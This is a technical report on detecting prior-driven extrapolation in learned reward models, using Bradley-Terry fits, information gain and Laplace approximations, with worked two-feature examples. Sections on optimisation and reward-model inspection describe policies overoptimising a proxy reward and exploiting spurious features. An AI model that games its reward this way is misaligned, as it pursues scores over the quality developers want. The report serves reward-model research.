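# Uncertainty estimation for detecting extrapolation in learned reward models

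## What a reward model knows and what it fills in

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response, or a state of some environment, a numerical score for how good it is. Developers usually train it on human comparisons, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. They then use the scores to train a second system, the policy, which produces the responses. When the policy is a language model, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model returns a score for any text, including kinds of text that no annotator judged, and the score alone doesn't show whether the text is of a kind that annotators judged. Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how much of a prediction comes from the comparisons and how much comes from assumptions built into the network before it was trained on them.

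### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it and marks the better one. To learn from such marks developers need a rule that connects them with scores, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the probability of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

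$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ under which the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising a loss, here in the form that *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives it:

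$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_i^-$ the other one. A pair in which the preferred response already leads by 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum. If it trails by 3, the pair adds 3.05, so most of the pressure on the parameters comes from pairs that the network still ranks wrongly. The network is commonly a pretrained language model that turns prompt and response into a feature vector $z$, a list of numbers, followed by a final layer that turns $z$ into the single score. In the simplest design that layer is a weighted sum, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top z$.

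Rewards enter the loss only as differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The level of the scores is the clearest example of something that comparisons cannot determine. As *RewardUQ* points out, several networks trained on the same pairs can differ by arbitrary constants, and these offsets could be mistaken for real disagreement. It is therefore safer to study predictions about the gap between two responses to one prompt.

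A value model predicts the total future reward from a state, or from taking an action in that state. In a board game, a reward model might score the final position, while a value model scores a position twenty moves earlier, so its score depends on what happens in between as well as on what counts as winning.

Developers now use learned reward models alongside automatic checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that they reward verified answers in mathematics and coding, and use human feedback or rubrics for other tasks. Rubrics are explicit criteria that a language model uses to grade responses. Methods for these other tasks vary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing scalar reward models with a generative one, a language model that reasons before giving its evaluation. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with both kinds of reward model, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a generative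 judge on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

### News summaries and a legal contract

Suppose developers train a reward model on comparisons between summaries of news articles, and the annotators preferred summaries that were short and opened with the main event. Someone then uses the model to score two summaries of a lease. One gives the rent and the term in a single sentence. The other takes four sentences and mentions a clause that lets the landlord end the lease at a month's notice. A tenant would want the longer one. But many settings of the network's parameters fit the news comparisons about equally well. Some of these settings favor short summaries everywhere, while others favor them only when nothing important is missing. They can therefore rank the two lease summaries differently, even though they rank most pairs of news summaries the same way.

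Bayesian statistics describes this situation with two distributions over the parameters. The prior, $p(\theta)$, holds before anyone takes the training data $D$ into account. The posterior holds afterwards, and weights each setting by how well it predicted the annotators' choices:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

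Every setting of $\theta$ yields a reward for every input, so the prior and the posterior each imply a distribution of predicted rewards for any input. The predicted gap between two news summaries may vary widely under the prior and hardly at all under the posterior, while the gap between the two lease summaries may vary almost as widely after training as before. Ordinary training keeps only one $\theta$, which is why *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) says that a scalar Bradley-Terry model provides no uncertainty.

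The spread over the lease is epistemic uncertainty: it comes from lack of knowledge, and a few hundred comparisons of contract summaries would shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels. Two news summaries can be so evenly matched that annotators split down the middle, and they would go on splitting however many more of them one asked. The variance of the label $Y$ (1 if the annotator prefers the first response, 0 if not) separates into the two parts:

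$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

For the evenly matched news summaries, suppose every plausible setting of $\theta$ gives a preference probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is then 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For the lease, suppose half of the plausible settings give 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.25, but now 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. A predicted probability near 0.5 is therefore not enough to distinguish evenly split annotators from a gap in the data.

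Researchers differ on how to model the noise in preference data. *RewardUQ* follows the more common convention, which treats the reward as a fixed function of the text and attributes all randomness to the annotator's choice, so any spread in the reward is epistemic. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, argue that preferences differ from person to person and shift with mood and context, and they have the network output a variance with each score. The common convention is better for detecting extrapolation, because a learned variance is itself a prediction. When a network trained on news scores a lease, the variance it predicts may be just as unfounded as the score.

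### Data-constrained and prior-driven predictions

In this report, a prediction is data-constrained if the training data have narrowed its spread substantially relative to the prior, and prior-driven if its posterior is still close to its prior. Information gain, the drop in entropy from prior to posterior, measures where a prediction falls on the continuum between the two.

These definitions need the comparison with the prior because a small posterior spread doesn't always come from training data. Suppose two lease summaries differ by a comma. Their feature vectors nearly coincide, so almost every setting of the parameters gives them nearly the same reward, before training as well as after. The posterior spread of the gap is tiny even though the news comparisons did nothing to shrink it, and someone who looked only at that spread would conclude that the model had ample evidence.

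The labels "data-constrained" and "prior-driven" apply to predictions rather than inputs. The gap between a fluent summary of the lease and a string of garbled words may be thoroughly data-constrained, since annotators of news rejected garbled text too and the relevant features carry over. The gap between the short summary and the one with the termination clause may be prior-driven, although it concerns the same lease. So an out-of-distribution input, one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data, does not always require extrapolation, which here means prediction where the data do not settle the answer without help from the prior.

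Whether a score is data-constrained or prior-driven also doesn't determine whether it is correct. If news annotators were consistently misled by confident phrasing, the reward for confident phrasing is data-constrained and wrong. A prior-driven score can be right, and often will be if the pretrained network represents contracts sensibly.

### What serves as the prior in a neural network

Developers seldom write down a prior. They choose an architecture, a pretrained network to start from, initial values for the new weights (the initialisation) and perhaps a regulariser, which is a penalty on the weights. These choices determine which reward functions the network can express and which of those it learns when more than one fits the comparisons.

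The linear head shows the mechanism exactly. *RewardUQ* describes a version in which the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, and finding the most probable weights after training means minimising $L(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The regulariser is the prior in another notation. Before training, the predicted gap between two responses with feature vectors $z$ and $z'$ has variance $\lVert z - z'\rVert^2/\lambda$, so the pretrained features decide in advance which responses can differ much in reward. Setting the gradient to zero then gives the trained weights:

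$$\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\sigma_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the annotator's choice in pair $i$. The weights are a sum of feature differences that occurred in training. If some feature registers termination clauses, and no two news summaries in any pair ever differed in it, its weight is exactly zero. The model then scores leases as though termination clauses were worthless, and that zero looks no different from a zero on which thousands of annotators had agreed.

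Without the penalty, gradient descent leaves the same weight at its random starting value. *RewardUQ* exploits this in its ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several models, by pulling each model back towards its own random starting point. Architecture also affects how a reward model extrapolates. With a linear head, the reward changes at a constant rate along any feature, so a mild preference for shorter news summaries continues in a straight line to lengths that no annotator saw.

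Pretrained features may matter most in practice. *RewardUQ* ran the same uncertainty methods on generic Qwen 3 language models and on Skywork reward models, which had already been tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods that keep the language model fixed and train only a head on top did significantly better with the Skywork models, on a score that credits confident correct rankings and penalises confident mistakes. The word "prior" is ambiguous here, because those 26 million pairs are evidence about human preferences but belong to the prior for someone who then trains a head on 62,000 further pairs. Whether a prediction is data-constrained or prior-driven depends on which training set is meant, and a prior-driven prediction may still rest on a lot of earlier data.

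### Where optimisation leads

A reward model would seldom have to extrapolate if it scored only texts like its training data, but policies move away from that data as they are trained. Lou and colleagues stress that the comparisons date from before the policy's training. Each update then changes the policy in whatever direction raises its score. Hahami and colleagues describe how this pressure pushes the policy into out-of-distribution regions, where scores rise but responses don't improve. Overoptimisation means raising the learned reward past the point where true quality stops rising with it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this divergence experimentally in 2023.

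Simply selecting the highest-scoring response is enough to favour responses whose scores are unreliable. Suppose 1,000 candidate responses have equal true quality. For 900 of them, the training data determine the reward well, and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other 100, the scores are prior-driven and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the best score among the 900 overstates quality by about 0.3 on average, and the best among the 100 by about 2.5. The top score overall will therefore almost always belong to one of the 100, purely because the reward model is least reliable there. Real errors are correlated, and the effect would be weaker in a network that tended to score unfamiliar text low, but developers rarely design for that tendency.

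The usual safeguard penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. This slows the drift, but the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not from the comparison data. A summariser asked about leases can therefore stay very close to its original behaviour and still produce only text that the news data never covered.

### Reading a reward model

People also inspect reward models directly to find out what a policy will learn to pursue. They plot scores across a range of inputs or compute attributions, which assign parts of the score to parts of the input. These methods show the whole function, including the parts that come from the prior.

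A reward model can match the true reward on familiar inputs while computing something else. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks on the true reward of simple environments, using runs of an expert policy, so neither human error nor ambiguous comparisons could explain the results. In one small grid environment, a goal block appeared at random in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The network matched the true reward closely on such transitions, but it had in effect learned to return 1 whenever no goal block was visible. A saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, suggested the mismatch, and hand-made inputs confirmed it. The network gave close to 1 when the goal was deleted from the image, and about 0 when a second goal was added, even though the agent had just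 reached one of them. With many goals, the output turned negative.

Michaud and colleagues write about spurious features rather than priors, but the case fits the vocabulary above. When the agent covers the only goal, no goal is visible, so the training transitions were consistent with both rules. The network's preference for one of them must therefore have come from its architecture and training procedure. A plot of its scores against the number of goals in the picture would appear to show an aversion to goals. The plot would describe the network accurately but give no evidence about what the reward's designers wanted. In a world with an object that deletes all goals, a policy trained on this reward would head for that object and receive no true reward.

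Wrong scores did not always produce bad behaviour. In a modified grid with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, when the true rewards were 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and a policy trained on those scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A prior-driven score is therefore a reason to withhold trust, but it does not mean the policy will fail.

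The study's Atari experiments illustrate how an attribution can be prior-driven even at an input whose score is data-constrained. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen, which changes as soon as a point arrives. In Breakout, where the display lags by one step, it followed the ball. The network's predictions on ordinary Seaquest frames were well supported by data. But an attribution concerns what would happen if one region changed and the rest stayed the same, and the training frames never showed points arriving with the display frozen. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predicted reward became much noisier. Later methods, such as those in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), explain a reward by its value on alternative trajectories, so each alternative needs its own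 check on whether the training data cover it.

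## Computing how far the data moved a prediction

Training data cover some predictions better than others. For a reward model with a linear final layer, a short calculation measures how well they cover a given prediction by comparing the variance, before and after training, of the predicted reward gap between two responses.

Write $d = z - z'$ for the difference between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt. The predicted gap is then $g = \theta^\top d$. If the prior over the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, the gap is Gaussian as well, and its prior variance is

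$$v_0 = d^\top \Sigma_0\, d.$$

Training replaces $\Sigma_0$ with a posterior covariance $\Sigma_n$. The Bradley-Terry model does not lead to an exactly Gaussian posterior, but the posterior has a single peak, and a Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there is usually a fair substitute. Its covariance follows from

$$\Sigma_n^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i), \qquad v_n = d^\top \Sigma_n\, d,$$

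where $d_i$ is the feature difference in training pair $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the annotator's choice. Statisticians call the inverse of a covariance matrix the precision. Each comparison adds precision along its own feature difference and none at right angles to it. The amount depends on the logistic weight $w_i$, which is 0.25 when the model rates the two responses equally and about 0.05 when it gives one of them a 95 percent chance. A label that the model could have predicted narrows the posterior less. The formula sums over comparisons, so anyone who trained with a loss averaged over $n$ pairs must multiply the penalty coefficient by $n$ to get the prior precision that belongs here.

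A Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$. Subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy leaves the information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}(d) = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{v_0}{v_n}.$$

With natural logarithms, the gain is measured in nats. A gain of 0.35 nats means that training halved the variance of the gap, and a gain of 0.69 nats means that it halved the standard deviation.

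The idea of measuring learning by a drop in entropy goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Lindley measured information about parameters. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) distinguished that from information about the prediction at a point where one cannot take measurements. The second kind is the relevant one for a reward model that scores leases after training on news.

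### An example with two features

Suppose the final layer has two features. The first measures a summary's formality, and the second indicates whether it mentions a termination clause. The two weights are independent under the prior, each with variance 1. The training set has 40 pairs of news summaries. In every pair, one summary is more formal by one unit and neither mentions a termination clause, so every feature difference is $(1,0)$. The annotators prefer the more formal summary in 20 pairs and the less formal one in the other 20.

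By symmetry, the trained weight on formality is zero. The model therefore gives each choice a probability of one half, so each comparison has a logistic weight of 0.25, and the 40 comparisons together add 10 to the precision for formality. The posterior precisions are then 11 for formality and 1 for the termination clause. The Gaussian approximation is close here, giving the formality weight a variance of $1/11 = 0.091$, compared with an exact posterior variance of about 0.093.

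Both trained weights are zero. The formality weight is zero because of 40 annotators' choices, and the other because the prior mean is zero. The table gives the variances and gains for five pairs of new responses, each identified by its feature differences.

| Feature difference | Prior variance | Posterior variance | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.091 | 1.20 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
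| (3, 0) | 9 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.09 | 0.30 |

Variance and gain agree in the first two rows, but the next two show that variance alone can mislead in both directions. A pair that differs by $(3,0)$ has a posterior variance of 0.82, not far below the 1 of the unlearned $(0,1)$. A threshold on variance would probably treat the two alike, even though training cut the variance of the $(3,0)$ gap from 9, a factor of 11. The pair that differs by $(0,0.2)$ has the smallest variance in the table, but the comparisons did not reduce it. This gap was already small under the prior, like the gap between the two lease summaries that differed by a comma.

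The last row mixes a feature that the data cover with one that they don't. Its gain is 0.30, well below the midpoint between 1.20 and 0, because the uncovered feature accounts for almost all of the remaining variance. The gain falls less when the difference in the uncovered feature is smaller, and is still 1.04 for a difference of $(1,0.2)$.

### What the variance is still needed for

The posterior variance, or its square root, measures how wrong a prediction may be, unlike the gain. The $(3,0)$ gap has a standard deviation of 0.90, so within two standard deviations the probability of preferring the first response could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.86. For $(0,0.2)$ the range is only 0.40 to 0.60. A developer who wants to know how much true quality could be lost by choosing the wrong response should look first at the variance. By that measure the $(3,0)$ gap is the riskier of the two, even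 though the data inform it well.

The small variance of $(0,0.2)$ depends on the prior being right about the size of the weight. If tenants valued termination clauses so highly that the true weight was 10, the true gap would be 2, ten posterior standard deviations from the prediction, and none of the 40 comparisons could have revealed it. It makes sense to report the variance and the gain together, because a small variance is supported by the data when the gain is large but is only as reliable as the prior when the gain is near zero.

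Multiplying $d$ by any constant multiplies both variances by the square of that constant, so their ratio stays the same and $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ have equal gains. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) states the general property that the entropy drop does not change under linear transformations of the unknown quantity. This is convenient when two reward models express their scores in different units, but it also means that the gain does not depend on the length of $d$. A difference of $(30,0)$ would also have a gain of 1.20, even though every training pair differed by a single unit and nobody has checked whether the effect of formality stays proportional over thirty units.

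The formula assumes that the reward is linear, so learning the slope in one place determines it everywhere. The calculation therefore treats $(30,0)$ like a point within the data, except for its larger size. MacKay noted that his own criteria all make a similar assumption, that the hypothesis space (the set of functions the model considers possible) contains the true function, and he thought this might be their main weakness. The variance does grow with distance (the standard deviation at $(30,0)$ is 9), which is a second reason to keep it next to the gain.

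### The divergence between posterior and prior

Several other quantities go by the name of information gain or sit close to it. The one that people most easily confuse with the entropy drop is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how different the two distributions are in any respect. For a Gaussian gap with prior mean $m_0$ and posterior mean $m_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac12\left[\ln\frac{v_0}{v_n} + \frac{v_n}{v_0} - 1 + \frac{(m_n - m_0)^2}{v_0}\right].$$

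Half of the first term in the brackets is the information gain. The last term measures the shift of the mean, which does not affect the gain.

In the example, the mean of the $(1,0)$ gap does not move, the divergence is 0.74 nats, and the gain is 1.20 nats. If all 40 annotators had chosen the more formal summary, the trained weight would be about 2.65 and the model would give each choice a probability of 0.93. The logistic weights would fall to 0.06 and the posterior precision to 3.5. The gain would drop to 0.62 nats, while the divergence would rise to 3.8 nats, nearly all of it from the shift of the mean.

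Unanimous annotators leave a smaller gain than divided ones because their labels hardly distinguish one large weight from another. For example, 40 identical labels have a probability of 0.91 under a weight of 6 and 0.96 under a weight of 7. The posterior mean lies almost five standard deviations above zero, so the labels firmly establish the sign of the preference, but they establish its size only roughly. Someone who only needs to know which response is better can be confident here despite the modest gain, but a policy trained to maximise the score also responds to the size of the gap.

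Outside the Gaussian case the two measures can differ more. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the entropy drop for a particular data set is negative when the posterior is less concentrated than the prior, while the divergence is never negative and does not show which of the two is more concentrated. *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) discusses the puzzle that a negative drop creates for anyone who expects data always to add information. Suppose a developer starts out 90 percent sure that tenants don't care about termination clauses, and comparisons of lease summaries bring this down to 50 percent. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, so the entropy drop is −0.37, although the developer has learned something and the divergence is 0.51. If the comparisons instead leave the developer 90 percent sure of the opposite, the entropy drop is zero and the divergence is 1.76.

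A check that flagged every low gain would wrongly flag that last prediction, where the data reversed the prior. This can't happen in the linear model with Gaussian distributions, because a gain of zero there means that no comparison added precision along $d$, so none moved the mean along $d$ either. When the posterior has several peaks, it is worth computing the divergence as well before calling a prediction prior-driven.

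The entropy drop, or gain, also depends on the scale. For $(1,0)$, the 40 evenly split comparisons yield a gain of 1.20 when it is computed for the reward gap $g$, but about 1.00 for the preference probability $\sigma(g)$, because the logistic function is not linear. The divergence is 0.74 on either scale. Thresholds for the gain therefore make sense only if everyone computes it on the reward gap.

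### What one more label would teach

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the entropy drop and the KL divergence are equal when averaged over all the data sets possible under the model. This average is the mutual information between data and parameters. People planning which labels to collect don't yet know what the labels will be, so they have to use this average, and either measure gives the same result. The choice of measure matters to anyone examining a reward model after training, because the two can differ for one actual set of labels.

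Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the planning problem the form that most later work uses. They ask how much the next label $y$ at an input $x$ would teach about the parameters, and write it as

$$I(y;\theta \mid x, D) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the label under the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy that would remain if we knew $\theta$. The difference is large when plausible parameter settings make confident but contradictory predictions, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is 0.37 nats for the lease example in the first section, where half of the settings predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, and zero for the evenly matched news summaries. The formula takes little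 computation because it needs only the entropies of a yes-or-no label, not a new posterior for each candidate question.

Learning rewards from comparisons is one of its main applications. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses it with rewards that are linear in a set of features, much like the model here, to choose the comparison whose answer should most reduce the entropy of the weights.

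This quantity depends on what is left to learn, whereas the information gain depends on what the model has already learned. In the two-feature example, one more label would have an expected gain of 0.094 nats for a pair that differs by $(0,1)$, 0.080 for $(3,0)$, 0.011 for $(1,0)$ and 0.005 for $(0,0.2)$. These values rank the pairs as posterior variance does, so using them to detect extrapolation leads to the same two mistakes. *Some Properties of Expected Information Gain* (2026) derives this agreement for Gaussian processes, which place a Gaussian prior on whole functions. With numerical observations of noise variance $\sigma^2$, one observation at a point whose predictive variance is $v$ has an expected gain of $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$, which rises whenever $v$ does. With preference labels the gain also depends on the predicted probability, but that is the same for every pair in this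 example because every predicted gap is zero.

The check has to measure how far training reduced uncertainty about the underlying gap, because the entropy of the next label can stay the same even when the model has learned a lot about the gap. Before any training, the model gave either outcome of a $(1,0)$ comparison a probability of one half, and after 40 evenly split comparisons it still does. The label's entropy is 0.69 nats both times, although the variance of the gap has fallen by a factor of 11. The remaining entropy comes from the annotators' own disagreement. This aleatoric part would mask the epistemic part in any gain computed on labels.

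The literature does not distinguish between these terms. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use "information gain" for the mutual information between parameters and a new observation. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, which trains a model of an environment from as few real trials as possible, use the same phrase for the KL divergence of a predicted reward. Their "prior" is the prediction just before the latest data point, so it already includes all the earlier data. Using the variance of that prior in the formula for $\mathrm{IG}(d)$ would measure the effect of a single observation.

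### One number for the whole model

The entropy drop for all the weights together is half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants:

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_0}{\det \Sigma_n}.$$

In the example this total is $\tfrac12\ln(11 \times 1) = 1.20$ nats. It equals the gain for $(1,0)$ because all of the information concerns that direction. The model has learned nothing about termination clauses, but the total doesn't show this. If 20 of the 40 comparisons had differed by $(0,1)$ instead, with labels again evenly split, both precisions would be 6 and the total would rise to 1.79, while the gain for $(1,0)$ would fall to 0.90.

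The total information gained about the parameters is an upper bound on the gain for any single prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that when observations are independent given the parameters, they carry at least as much information about the parameters as about any future observation. The same holds for a reward gap, which is a function of the parameters. If the total is near zero, every prediction is therefore driven by the prior. But a large total doesn't show that the data moved any particular prediction much. If training raises the precision of each weight from 1 to 1.01 in a model with 1,000 features, the total is about 5 nats, four times that of the two-feature model, but the gain for any single gap is only 0.005 nats.

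This gap between knowing the parameters and knowing a prediction also underlies an objection to choosing queries by how much information they give about the parameters. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) calls that rule the state of the art, but cites work by Wilde and colleagues which found that reducing the entropy of the weights may be the wrong aim when the weights are not the end goal. In a large network, many directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the responses a policy will produce, but information about them still adds to the determinant.

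### Why the check belongs on reward differences

All the figures so far concern gaps between two responses. Comparisons fix rewards only up to an additive constant, and the uncertainty about that constant enters every individual score. This is a problem for attaching a gain to each response separately, which would be more convenient because a reward model scores one response at a time.

Most final layers include an intercept, a constant $b$ added to every score, so that $r = \theta^\top z + b$. If the intercept in the two-feature example has a prior variance of 1, its posterior variance is still 1 after training, because it cancels from every comparison. The variance of the score for a single response with features $(1,0)$ then falls from $1+1=2$ before training to $0.091+1=1.09$ afterwards, a gain of 0.30. The gap between this response and one with features $(0,0)$ still has a gain of 1.20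 from the same data. Increasing the intercept's prior variance has no effect on any preference the model can express, but it can make the gain for the single score arbitrarily small. With a prior variance of 100, that gain would be 0.005.

Houlsby and colleagues avoid the problem from the start by carrying out all inference on the difference $g(u,v) = f(u) - f(v)$ between the values of two items. If $k$ is the prior covariance of $f$, the prior variance of the difference is

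$$k(u,u) + k(v,v) - 2k(u,v),$$

and whatever the two items have in common drops out. The same expression with posterior covariances gives the posterior variance, so the calculation carries over to models that are not linear in a fixed set of features. For language models the two items should be responses to the same prompt, because the scores may contain a different arbitrary constant for each prompt.

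Developers sometimes add a loss term to fix the arbitrary constant in the rewards. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the pair towards being centred on zero. This makes the ensemble members agree about the level of the scores, but the agreement comes from the penalty rather than the annotators' comparisons. The penalty can also affect the gap between two rewards. With a linear head, a feature shared by both responses in each training pair cancels from their difference and doubles in their sum, so the penalty pushes the feature's weight towards zero even though no comparison provides evidence about it. The gap for a later pair that differs in this feature would then appear well determined. The penalty therefore has to be counted as part of the prior and included in $\Sigma_0$, so that the gain doesn't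 attribute its effect to the data.

Working with differences also requires more than an error bar for each response. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each reward and obtains the largest plausible gap by subtracting the bottom of one interval from the top of the other. Suppose two lease summaries both mention the termination clause and one is more formal, so their features for formality and the clause are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Their scores have posterior standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.00, so intervals of one standard deviation would allow the gap to differ from its mean by up to 2.04 in either direction. The gap's actual standard deviation is 0.30, because both scores include the same unknown weight for the clause, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Computing this requires the covariance between the two scores, or a set of parameter settings drawn from the posterior,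 with both responses scored under each of them.

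## Gaussian and variational posteriors for a reward model

With two features, the information gain can be computed in one line of arithmetic, but a reward model built on a language model has billions of parameters. A covariance matrix over 7 billion parameters would have 7 billion rows, which is too large to store. Developers therefore treat only part of the network as uncertain and approximate the posterior over that part with a distribution they can store. Either step can make a prediction look constrained by the data when it is driven by the prior.

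### A linear head on frozen features

The option that needs the least compute keeps the language model fixed and treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. *RewardUQ* calls this a Bayesian linear head. A developer runs every training response through the language model once, stores the feature vectors, and finds the most probable weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ by minimising the penalised loss. The Laplace approximation then uses the Gaussian from the two-feature example, centred on $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, as the posterior. Its precision matrix $H = \Sigma_n^{-1}$ is the prior precision plus the weighted sum over comparisons. This is also the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. A gap with feature difference $d$ has prior variance $\lVert d\rVert^2/\lambda$ and posterior variance $d^\top H^{-1} d$, so the gain can be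 computed without sampling. With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries, and a single graphics card can invert it in seconds. After that, computing the gain for each new pair takes little more compute than scoring the pair.

The logistic weights $w_i$ depend on the trained parameters, so adding comparisons in batches means recomputing the whole sum after every update. Das and colleagues avoided this by dropping the weights, and *RewardUQ* does the same to keep its evaluation practical. Each comparison then adds at least four times the precision it should. In the two-feature example, the 40 comparisons along $(1,0)$ give a precision of 41 instead of 11. The variance is 0.024 instead of 0.091, too small by a factor of 3.7, and the gain rises from 1.20 to 1.86 nats.

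The shortcut's error differs between predictions, so multiplying all standard deviations by one adjustable factor, as *RewardUQ* does, cannot correct it. The variance for $(0,1)$ is still correctly 1, while the error along $(1,0)$ depends on labels that the shortcut does not use. If all 40 annotators had agreed, the correct precision would be 3.5, and 41 would be about 12 times too high. The shortcut can also reverse the order of two gains. With the true weights, 60 unanimous comparisons along $(0,1)$ would yield a gain of 0.67, compared with 1.20 from the 40 split ones along $(1,0)$. Without the weights, the gains are 2.06 and 1.86. Setting every weight to 0.25 would keep the update computationally light and be correct for split labels, but it would still overstate what unanimous labels contribute. One pass with the true weights after training removes the error entirely.

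*RewardUQ*'s formulas use the same $\lambda$ for an averaged fit and a summed Hessian, so the factor of $n$ between an averaged and a summed loss matters here too. With a penalty coefficient of 1 and 40 pairs, the precision along $(1,0)$ rises only from 40 to 50, a gain of 0.11 nats. Putting $\lambda = 1$ into $H$ would give a gain of 1.20 nats.

### Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters

With a frozen language model, the head can only use distinctions that the pretrained features already make. Developers can include part of the language model in the posterior by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) count about 6 million such trainable parameters for a 7-billion-parameter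 Llama 2 model with rank-8 adapters. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, trains the adapters in the ordinary way and then fits a Gaussian around the trained values. The prior on every adapter parameter is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\lambda$.

A full covariance over 6 million parameters would still have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers. Within a layer, they write the curvature as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. One factor describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter, one factor has only 8 rows, but the other has 4,096 and is as large as the pretrained weight matrix, so they store a low-rank approximation of it.

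The Kronecker form can increase the precision of weights that the comparisons provide no information about. Suppose a weight matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and 20 comparisons concern only the weight from the first input to the first output, while another 20 concern only the weight from the second input to the second output. If every comparison has a logistic weight of 0.25, these two weights should each gain 5 in precision and the other two should gain nothing. The Kronecker product instead spreads the same total evenly, adding 2.5 to all four. With a prior precision of 1, the two weights without any comparisons then have an information gain of 0.63 nats each, when it should be zero.

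To turn uncertain weights into an uncertain reward, Laplace-LoRA linearises the network around the trained weights:

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y) + J(x,y)^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $J(x,y)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter parameters. This gradient takes the place of the feature vector. With $d = J(x,y) - J(x,y')$, the prior variance of the gap is again $\lVert d\rVert^2/\lambda$, the posterior variance is $d^\top \Sigma_n d$, and the gain follows in closed form.

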